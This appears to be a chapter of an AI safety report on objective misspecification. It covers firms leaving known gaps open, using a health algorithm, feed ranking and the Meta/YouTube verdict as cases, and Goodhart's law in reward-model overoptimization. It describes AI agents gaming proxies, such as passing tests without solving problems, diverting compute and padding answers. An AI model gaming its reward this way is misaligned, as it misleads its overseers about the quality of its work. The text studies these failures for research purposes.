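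Language models have made it easier to express values that people discuss often and can illustrate with examples. In 2017 a developer needed hundreds of comparisons to convey what a backflip looks like, but today one can often explain a preference in a paragraph. The improvement is probably smaller for professional judgement that rarely appears in writing, and a model used as a judge cannot account for facts it isn't given. A team that wants to use a model's judgements as its objective should compare them with the designers' own on answers from late in training, because agreement on ordinary answers is weak evidence of agreement on the unusual ones that training will produce.

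## When a known gap is left in to save money or time

Suppose the hospital's managers know that the software will leave people with kidney stones waiting for hours unless a nurse rates each patient's pain every half hour. They launch it without the ratings to avoid paying for two more nurses per shift.

A misspecification has this origin if the designer knew about the gap before deployment, could have closed it, could estimate the expense, delay or lost revenue involved, and chose not to close it. A general suspicion that the objective is wrong somewhere does not count, because every sensible designer suspects that.

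Leaving a known gap open can be the right decision. If the hospital can get the nurses needed to close it only by taking them from intensive care, its patients as a whole may be worse off. An investigator who finds a known gap still has to compare the resources needed to close it with the harm it causes, and ask who bears that harm.

### Who pays for the gap

Suppose a fix would cost a firm \$2 million and prevent \$10 million of expected harm, such as a 5% chance of a \$200 million disaster. The fix would leave society as a whole \$8 million better off. But if the firm bears only 10% of the harm, the fix saves it only \$1 million. The firm therefore comes out \$1 million ahead by declining the fix, while other people are left with \$9 million of expected harm.

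Let $c$ be the cost of the fix, $H$ the expected harm it prevents and $s$ the share of that harm that falls on the firm. The fix pays for itself, from the firm's point of view, when

$$sH > c \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{c}{H}$$

In this example, $c/H$ is 20%.

| Firm's share of the harm | What the fix saves the firm | Firm's net gain from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$1 million | −\$1 million |
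| 20% | \$2 million | 0 |
| 50% | \$5 million | \$3 million |
| 100% | \$10 million | \$8 million |

The fix, the harm and the engineers' knowledge are the same in every row.

The firm's share of the cost is often small because many of the people harmed never win compensation. If half of them realise what caused the harm, half of those sue, and 40% of those who sue win full compensation, the firm bears 10% of the cost. Bad publicity and lost customers add to its share.

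Leaving a gap in to save money doesn't always harm other people. An app that sorts holiday photos might misfile one in a hundred because a better model would double the price. Customers who know this and still choose the cheaper app bear the harm themselves and share in the saving. The hospital's patients had no such choice. Even if a fix cost \$12 million and prevented only \$10 million of harm, the people harmed could reasonably object if none of the saving reached them.

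### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. The standard example is a school, which can cheaply measure test scores but not creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply Holmström and Milgrom's result to AI.

Suppose a teacher divides ten hours a week between test practice and problem-solving, and her pupils' benefit is the product of the hours spent on each. On a fixed salary, she spends five hours on each, for a benefit of 25. A bonus for test scores leads her to spend eight hours on test practice and two on problem-solving. Scores go up, but the benefit falls to 16, so the school does better without the bonus.

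Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw the same lesson for self-driving cars. Because cooperative driving is hard to reward, a designer may need to keep the reward for speed weaker than it could be. Sometimes she should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

The teacher analogy fits less well for a system trained from scratch. A teacher on a fixed salary still cares about her pupils, but such a system has no similar motive and will neglect an unrewarded task unless it helps with a rewarded one. A chat assistant is closer to the teacher because it starts with habits learned from human writing, and a weaker reward leaves more of those habits intact.

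A designer can underestimate the harm from a known gap by basing the estimate on how things worked before the system was introduced. Before the hospital had its software, nurses would sometimes move a patient in agony up the queue. If the software rewards only short waits for patients with high triage scores, that stops. Leaving pain out of the objective therefore makes the treatment of pain worse than it was.

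Often a designer could measure what she wants in a single case, but doing so thousands of times would take too much time or money. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's objective would be how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Nobody has time for that on every training run, so the designer settles for something like whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

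If an inspection costs \$100 and training takes 100,000 cleanings, inspecting all of them costs \$10 million, while inspecting 1% costs \$100,000. Amodei and colleagues suggest training methods for the second case, where the robot sees its true reward only occasionally and has to learn which easily measured signals predict it. The robot must not be able to tell which cleanings someone will inspect, or it may clean properly only during those.

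### Whether competition closes the gap

A firm whose AI pursues the wrong thing wastes money, so one might expect the market to correct the problem. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines a version of this argument. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents divide computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. An agent that diverts some capacity keeps going until

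$$m\,\Pi_a = \frac{\psi}{b_0 + b}$$

On the left, $\Pi_a$ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and $m$ is the fraction of profits owners can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that would hit all firms. The right side is the agent's gain in proxy score from diverting one more unit. This gain shrinks as the diverted capacity $b$ grows, and the constants $\psi$ and $b_0$ set its size.

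Price changes limit diversion somewhat. When agents divert capacity, firms have less use for workers, wages fall, and each remaining unit of useful AI work becomes more profitable. But diversion also makes the disaster more likely. If the disaster would destroy half of output, a rise in its probability from 10% to 40% lowers $m$ from 0.95 to 0.8. This makes useful work less attractive to the agent but doesn't affect the agent's proxy score.

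Each investor takes the risk of disaster as given, because one firm adds a negligible amount to it. Under the conditions of the one-sector model, investors therefore install too much AI capacity, but in a two-sector example they install too little in one sector.

The model concerns agents that divert capacity rather than firms that knowingly leave gaps, but in both cases the decision-maker ignores harm to others. The model does not establish how large the problem is. Pinter got rough parameter values by asking leading AI models, whose central estimates implied fairly low diversion.

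### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial program for doing this. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but its manufacturer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year, using cost data that insurance records already contained.

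The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score above which the hospital selected patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients generated about \$1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust the health system.

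In one of two estimates of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill the patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance, so it measures the whole disparity rather than what a better target would achieve.

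The second test addresses that question more directly. The researchers trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
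| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. But it was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that runs the programme partly to save money.

The evidence suggests that the manufacturer chose cost for convenience and did not intend the bias. Costs were well measured and easy to get, while health has no single measure. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies also used cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable and say that such biases can arise inadvertently.

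The manufacturer must have known that cost and illness differ. There is only weak evidence that it knew how this difference affected Black patients, because the study includes no design documents that would show whether it did. But researchers had known for at least two decades that the country spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, so the manufacturer could have found out.

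The manufacturer received something close to a real-life version of the imagined colleague's warning when it heard about the results. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, confirmed the results, and then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. The new target reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84%.

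A firm that acts once someone points out a problem probably hadn't noticed it, which suggests that the racial disparity was at least partly a failure of foresight. But the researchers were working unpaid and their findings would become public, so the fix was cheaper, and refusing it more embarrassing, than at the design stage.

### Ranking posts by engagement

Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and shares. Users supply this data for free by using the product. Asking them which posts they want to see takes effort, and ranking posts by their answers may reduce advertising revenue if people then spend less time on the site.

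In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues measured the difference. In February 2023, they recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, along with the most recent posts from accounts that person followed. The users then rated each post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see it.

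Of the political posts chosen by the algorithm, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. The users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Across all topics, though, they slightly preferred what the algorithm chose, so engagement has some value as a proxy.

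The researchers also tested the alternative of re-ranking the collected posts by whether each user had said she wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility but tended to show people more posts from their own side. The study gives no estimate of the revenue Twitter would have lost, because the re-ranking covered only posts already collected and nobody ran the site that way.

The audit is good evidence of the effects of ranking by engagement, but not direct evidence of what Twitter knew. The ranking code that Twitter published a few weeks later provides some evidence of that. It counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like, but it also subtracted points for posts that users were likely to report or ask to see less of. The engineers evidently knew that engagement alone would promote unwanted posts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that Facebook had also acknowledged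 by 2018 that chasing clicks could damage long-term engagement. Neither fact establishes that anyone at Twitter knew about the effect on political hostility.

Whether this is misspecification also depends on what Twitter's managers wanted. If, on reflection, they wanted users to see posts they valued, and settled for engagement because it was cheaper, the objective was misspecified. If they wanted engagement because it sells advertising, the algorithm had the objective they intended. The problem would then be a conflict between the company and its users, and telling the company that its objective is wrong wouldn't change much.

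### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent after considering what the companies knew about their products. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., had sued over her compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube, which began in childhood and which she said had worsened her depression and other mental health problems. The jury awarded her \$3 million in compensation and \$3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

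On Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes when asked whether Meta knew, "or should it reasonably have known", that the way it had built or ran Instagram was dangerous, or likely to be, to minors who used the app in a foreseeable way. They gave the same answer on the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* overstates this finding by reporting that the jury determined the companies "knew" of the danger. The jury's answer covers both a company that knew and left the gap in, and one that should have known but may have lacked foresight.

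The punitive damages are better evidence. CBS News reported that jurors found the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". Under California law, each of these involves some awareness, such as consciously disregarding other people's safety or concealing a known fact. K.G.M.'s lawyers also presented internal documents that, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era*, demonstrated that executives knew about and discussed addictive effects on children. Two of the 12 jurors consistently sided with the companies, but California requires only nine to agree.

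Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single ...". Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming platform rather than a social media site. At trial, the companies had argued that K.G.M.'s family history and her difficulties at home and school played a larger part.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Meta and YouTube a new trial. According to Telegraph India's *US judge denies Meta, YouTube bid for new trial*, she held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, does not cover the companies' own design choices. Both companies gave notice of appeal in July and were to submit their arguments later, ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

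K.G.M. blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters as well as algorithmic recommendations, and only the recommendations clearly involve an AI objective. Subject to the appeals, the verdict is therefore fairly strong evidence that the companies knew their designs could harm children, but much weaker evidence that anyone knew a particular ranking objective was at fault and had estimated the cost of replacing it.

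### Gaps that a designer means to close later

Designers accused of ignoring a known gap often reply that they planned to fix it once they had learned more. Planned iteration has its own row in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's table and can be the best policy for everyone.

Imagine that the hospital is not sure which of two pain measures will work. Buying one now costs \$2 million and has a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case the hospital finds out after six months and pays another \$2 million for the other. If it launches without either, six months of records will reveal which to buy. Let $h$ be the harm, in millions, that patients suffer in six months without a working measure. The expected total costs are

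$$\text{Fix now: } 2 + 0.5\,(2 + h) \qquad \text{Wait: } 2 + h$$

Waiting costs less than fixing now whenever the harm, $h$, is below \$2 million. If the harm is \$1 million, waiting costs \$3 million and fixing now costs \$3.5 million. If it is \$4 million, waiting costs \$6 million and fixing now costs \$5 million.

But the patients bear most of $h$. A hospital that bears only 10% of it will compare $2 + 0.5(2 + 0.1h)$ with $2 + 0.1h$ and prefer to wait unless the harm exceeds \$20 million. The hospital may therefore sincerely plan to revise later even when waiting is bad for everyone else.

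An investigator should look for signs that the plan to fix the gap was real, such as a review date, a budget, and someone assigned to collect the missing information. She should also check that the harm in the meantime was small and reversible. Delay can also make an objective harder to replace, for example if a sales team comes to base its forecasts on the revenue from an engagement objective after launch.

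### Making the firm bear more of the harm

Liability is the most direct remedy because it raises the firm's share $s$. In the example, raising $s$ from 10% to just over 20% is enough to get the firm to pay for the fix, without any new technology.

The \$6 million award is tiny by this standard. Meta's part was \$4.2 million, and *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (KIOS, 2026) called the sum minuscule for companies worth trillions. But the trial was a test case for thousands of others. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by state attorneys general over harm to teenagers and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The settlement was more than \$18 billion according to *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (The Straits Times, 2026), or \$17.1 billion according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*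 (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026).

Part of that settlement depended on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time. A company that closes a gap alone may lose users to rivals that leave it open, but that risk is smaller if its rivals close it too.

The wording on the verdict forms also affects deterrence. If companies were liable only for dangers they actually knew about, they would have a reason not to look for any. Holding them liable for dangers they should have known about removes much of that reason, though it also makes the verdict poor evidence that the company knew of a gap.

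Companies aren't held liable for every harm they cause. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, as Curley reported in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* (2026). Harm spread over millions of people, such as slightly more hostility in politics, may leave nobody with a loss large enough to sue over. A company also can't pay more than it has, so one that is worth \$1 billion and risks causing \$100 billion of harm could pay for at most 1% of that harm.

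### Disclosure, audits and the power to block a release

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that contracts can stay incomplete because someone who knows about a missing term may not mention it if doing so would reveal information that makes the deal worse for her. This also helps explain why firms keep quiet about known gaps. A duty to disclose those gaps before launch would prevent this silence. The hospital might disclose that the software ignores pain, what a fix would cost, and when the managers will review the decision. Doctors could then watch for patients in pain, and an investigator would later have a dated record of what the managers knew.

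Disclosure helps most when people can act on it. A business customer can choose another supplier, but a patient arriving by ambulance can't choose another hospital. Written admissions also help people who sue, so lawyers may advise engineers not to write anything down. Lower penalties for gaps that a firm disclosed in advance would reduce the incentive to avoid written records, as long as disclosing a gap did not excuse leaving it open forever.

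Independent audits do not rely on the firm's own account. Illinois lawmakers included them in SB 315, a bill on advanced AI. The two studies of deployed algorithms suggest that an audit's findings depend heavily on what auditors can see. Obermeyer and colleagues had the health algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, plus patients' medical records, so they could trace the bias to its cause and test a replacement. Milli and colleagues worked from users' feeds, so they could measure the effects of the ranking but could not learn what Twitter's engineers had known or what alternatives they had rejected.

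An auditor looking for known gaps needs access to design documents and test results, and should be free to ask what the objective leaves out. If she only checks whether the developer followed its own safety plan, she will miss any gap the plan does not mention. She also needs some financial independence from the developer, since an auditor who depends on a firm for next year's contract shares its interest in a clean report.

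An audit alone cannot stop a firm from launching a product with a known gap. OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Someone with the power to block a release can force the firm to fix the gap first, whatever share of the harm the firm would bear. But a reviewer who is blamed for disasters and not for delays will tend to block too much. She might insist that the firm spend \$12 million to prevent \$10 million of harm. She should therefore also consider the harm from delay, including to people who would have benefited from the product.

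### Cheaper evaluation and better specification

The remaining remedy is to make the fix cheaper. If software could do most of the pain checks and cut the cost from \$2 million to \$800,000, a hospital that bears 10% of the harm would pay for them without pressure from a court or regulator, because it would save \$1 million. Research on cheap evaluation is therefore valuable even to firms that care only about profit, though a cheap evaluation is itself a proxy and has to be good enough to prevent the harm.

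Firms may still spend too little on verification. In Pinter's model, owners can pay for verification that makes their AI agents less inclined to divert capacity. More verification by every firm does not necessarily leave people better off, because it raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets part of the gain. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help, because it reduces diversion and the risk of disaster without reducing useful production. Individual firms in the model have no reason to coordinate this shift.

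Better methods of specification help with a known gap only if they make it cheaper or faster to close. Inverse reward design, for example, is a method for inferring what a designer probably meant by an imperfect reward. It would not have helped at the hospital, where the managers already knew that patients in pain should wait less and had decided not to pay for it.

Google's photo software once labelled Black people as gorillas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a more ambitious approach to such failures, asking whether a photo-tagging system should also be rewarded for serving its firm's wider interests, such as advertising revenue, keeping employees and avoiding bad publicity. This would discourage offensive mistakes that a narrow tagging score doesn't count. But those measures would also leave out harm that costs the firm nothing, and a system whose objective matched its firm's interests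 perfectly would still turn down a \$2 million fix that saved the firm only \$1 million.

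## When a proxy fails only under strong optimization

A team may agree on what it wants, measure it well and make every correction it knows about, and still choose a proxy that fails once a system optimizes it hard enough. The proxy can be right in every case the designers check, because they mostly check ordinary cases, while an optimizer selects the cases that score highest.

Suppose the hospital's score is right about all but one in every 100,000 possible schedules, and rates those few far too highly. The designers check 1,000 schedules at random. They have a 99% chance of finding no errors, and if they find none, they reasonably conclude that the score is accurate. The software then searches a million schedules for the highest score. About ten of them have inflated scores, which are the highest, so the software picks one of those ten. A search of only 100 schedules would almost certainly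 have done no harm.

A proxy that fails only under strong optimization is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975 about statistics that governments use to control the money supply. In AI, the important variable is optimization pressure, or how far training or selection moves a system's behaviour towards high scores on its objective.

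### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. All four can arise when a developer uses the length of an answer as a proxy for its quality:

- Regressional: length reflects quality plus some unrelated noise, such as how wordy the writer is. Picking the longest answers partly means picking the wordiest writers.
- Extremal: longer answers are better within the usual range, but not far outside it. A 20-page answer to a simple question is worse than a paragraph.
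- Causal: well-informed writers produce longer answers, and it is their knowledge that makes the answers good. Padding adds length without adding knowledge.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the proxy, such as a writer who is paid by the word.

The regressional and extremal mechanisms matter most here because they can occur without an opponent or a mistake about causes. Regressional errors usually make optimization less useful than it looks, while extremal errors can make it harmful.

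### Light and heavy tails

Let $V$ be the true value of an answer, $X$ the error in its score and $U = V + X$ the score itself. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any total:

$$E[V \mid U = t] = \frac{t}{2}$$

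Answers that score 4 and 6 have expected true values of 2 and 3, so the scores are too high, but picking the higher-scoring answer is still better on average. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true value is a quarter of the score instead of half, which makes selection less efficient but still helpful.

The normal distribution has a light tail, so very large values are extremely rare. The result is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Financial returns have this kind of distribution.

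Suppose that the true values of a million answers follow a standard normal distribution, and that a fault in the scorer adds between 100 and 100,000 points to the scores of 1,000 randomly chosen answers. The other scores are exact. The top 1% by score contains the 1,000 misscored answers and the 9,000 best of the rest, and its average true value is about 2.4. The top 0.1% contains only misscored answers, whose average true value is about 0, no better than picking at random.

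Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V]$$

Extreme selection therefore achieves nothing. But if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger.

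The second result also requires the scorer's errors to be independent of answer quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that rates very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and none has a heavy tail. Even so, almost all of the very highest scores go to mediocre answers, because a large error on a mediocre answer is much more likely than an outstanding answer.

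### Strong, weak and benign cases

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, looked at whether the score still tracks the true value among the top-scoring options. They called Goodhart's law weak if the correlation there falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence, added a benign case and redefined the other two by what happens to the true value:

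| Case | True value under extreme selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Reaches its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero | Normal value, normal error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Value spread evenly from 0 to 1, exponential error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Exponential value, heavy-tailed error that is largest when the value is low |

In the weak example, if the average error is 0.1, the expected true value levels off at about 0.9, which most designers would accept. But under the newer definitions, "weak" also covers the case in which selection ends up no better than chance. In the strong example, a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster, so the danger depends on which answers have the large errors as well as on the weight of the tail.

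For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective a designer should be. If the proxy's overall correlation with the true value is 0.9, selecting fewer than about the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Few designers would worry about a proxy with a correlation of 0.99, but language model training routinely selects a much smaller fraction than 14%.

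*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for milder outcomes. The available measurements don't settle this. Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show whether the errors depend on quality.

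### Measuring over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether real reward models behave like this. Collecting human judgments at many levels of optimization would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

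They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved the model's behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ before optimization and $P(x)$ its probability afterwards. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the researchers calculated this as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-$n$ sampling closely followed the curve

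$$R(d) = d\,(a - bd)$$

The number $a$ determines how quickly the answers improve at first, and $b$ how quickly the proxy's faults overtake the improvement. The values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ are illustrative:

| Distance $d$ | True score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

The true score peaks at $d = 5$, and by $d = 10$ the improvement is all gone. Reaching the peak by best-of-$n$ sampling would require about 200 billion answers per prompt. The experiment used at most 60,000, or $d \approx 3.2$, so it could not have revealed the decline of a proxy as good as this one.

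The researchers chose the curve after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, which is much better evidence than fitting a curve to all the data. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed $d\,(a - b \ln d)$, which returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, rather than at twice that distance. But distances under the two methods are not comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement.

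Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, and more training data also reduced over-optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline in the true score mainly to the extremal mechanism, because simple regressional errors cannot make that score fall. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

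The main limitation is that the experiment used a reward model as its ground truth. It shows what happens when a small model imitates a larger one, but it doesn't capture any difference between the larger model and what people want.

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues reproduced it with smaller models and with a quarter of the training labels deliberately made wrong. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found it in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

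Kwa and colleagues proved that strong optimization should not make answers worse if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of answer quality, yet the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They think the most likely explanation for the decline is that the errors are not independent, because features that earn undeserved points, such as padding, also make answers worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the public ones.

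### When the proxy leaves something out

One reason errors and quality may be related is that a system has limited resources. If the proxy covers only some of what matters, the system can raise its score by taking resources away from the rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the example of a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. To represent users' limited attention, the example requires the squares of the quantities to add up to no more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure.

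Suppose the system starts with 1 for each attribute in the proxy and 7 for each of the others, and raises the first pair in step at the expense of the second:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the exchange is worthwhile, because the platform had neglected revenue and engagement. Past the middle row, each small gain in the proxy does more harm than good, and the system ends up worse than it started.

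Here the loss is limited, because diversity and well-being have nothing left to give up once they reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed proxy can become arbitrarily costly under these conditions:

- Every attribute adds to the true value and uses up a shared resource, so reducing one always makes room for more of another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any level of value the designers care to name. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this.
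- At least one attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough.

Complete optimization of the proxy then drives value below any given level, however low. This happens with any algorithm and any choice of attributes, as long as the proxy omits at least one.

The third condition is the easiest to doubt. A feed cannot be less diverse than one post repeated forever, so the harm from lost diversity has a limit. Community well-being can fall much further, but a recommender system would probably run out of ways to raise its proxy score by reducing it. The theorem also assumes that the system reaches the best achievable proxy score. It explains well why true value rises and then falls, but it doesn't show that real losses are unlimited.

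### Larger models and sudden failures

Pan and colleagues tested how far such failures depend on the capability of the system. They gave nine misspecified rewards to agents in simulations of traffic, the response to COVID, a video game called Riverraid and insulin treatment for diabetes. The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks:

| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
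|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
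| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies failed as the agents grew larger, four of them suddenly. In the COVID simulation, small networks tightened restrictions once infections were visible. Larger networks tightened them earlier, which kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low but caused political damage that the proxy didn't measure.

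Network size was only one kind of optimization pressure. The Riverraid proxy for smooth movement worked with larger networks, but under longer training it worked at first and then failed. In one traffic test, the true reward fell when the agent could control its acceleration more finely. A proxy that works with larger models may therefore still fail when another resource increases.

A high correlation between the proxy and the true reward did not prevent failure. In most failures, the two were still positively correlated, even in the behaviour of the fully trained agent.

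Not every designer would agree that all five were failures. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks made dangerous drops in blood sugar less likely but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because the extra insulin cost more than the hospital visits it avoided, but a doctor might well prefer the larger networks' treatment. The car that never merges is a more convincing failure because nobody wants that behavior.

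The results also differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who found that language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. They compared only these two sizes, and both models had already been trained to follow instructions, while most of the agents in the simulations had to learn everything from the reward. It is too early to say that larger models always exploit their proxies more.

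### Can any proxy withstand every optimizer?

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy as unhackable if no change in behaviour ever raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved that when a system can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

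An example with three plans shows why. Plan A has a true value of 10 and a proxy score of 10, plan B has 6 and 2, and plan C has 0 and 0. The proxy ranks the plans correctly. But a coin toss between A and C averages 5 on both measures, which is higher than B's proxy score and lower than B's true value. A system that switches from B to the coin toss therefore raises its score and lowers the true value, on average.

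This standard is stricter than most designers need. In the example, fully optimizing the proxy leads to plan A, which is also the best plan. The harm occurs only if training moves from B to the coin toss and stops there. If the system must choose one of the three plans and cannot toss a coin, the proxy is unhackable. Restricting the available policies can therefore make an imperfect proxy safe, though a system that can choose only from a short list is much less useful.

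Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much information about the designer's preferences an objective would need in order to be safe. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever policy scores best on a fixed objective, which judges only outcomes. Under their assumptions, the number of bits $I$ that the objective must contain about the true reward satisfies

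$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\,D(v, w)$$

Here $v$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $w$ is roughly the value a capable agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective, with a margin for variation. $D$ is the KL divergence between the flips of two coins that land heads with probabilities $v$ and $w$. Each outcome has an average probability that the agent could bring it about if it tried, and $p$ is the largest of these averages. Since the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, the objective has to identify a long list of safe ones.

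For example, if $v = 0.5$ and $w = 0.01$, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That is only about 290 megabytes, but a comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so getting that much information from comparisons would take billions of them.

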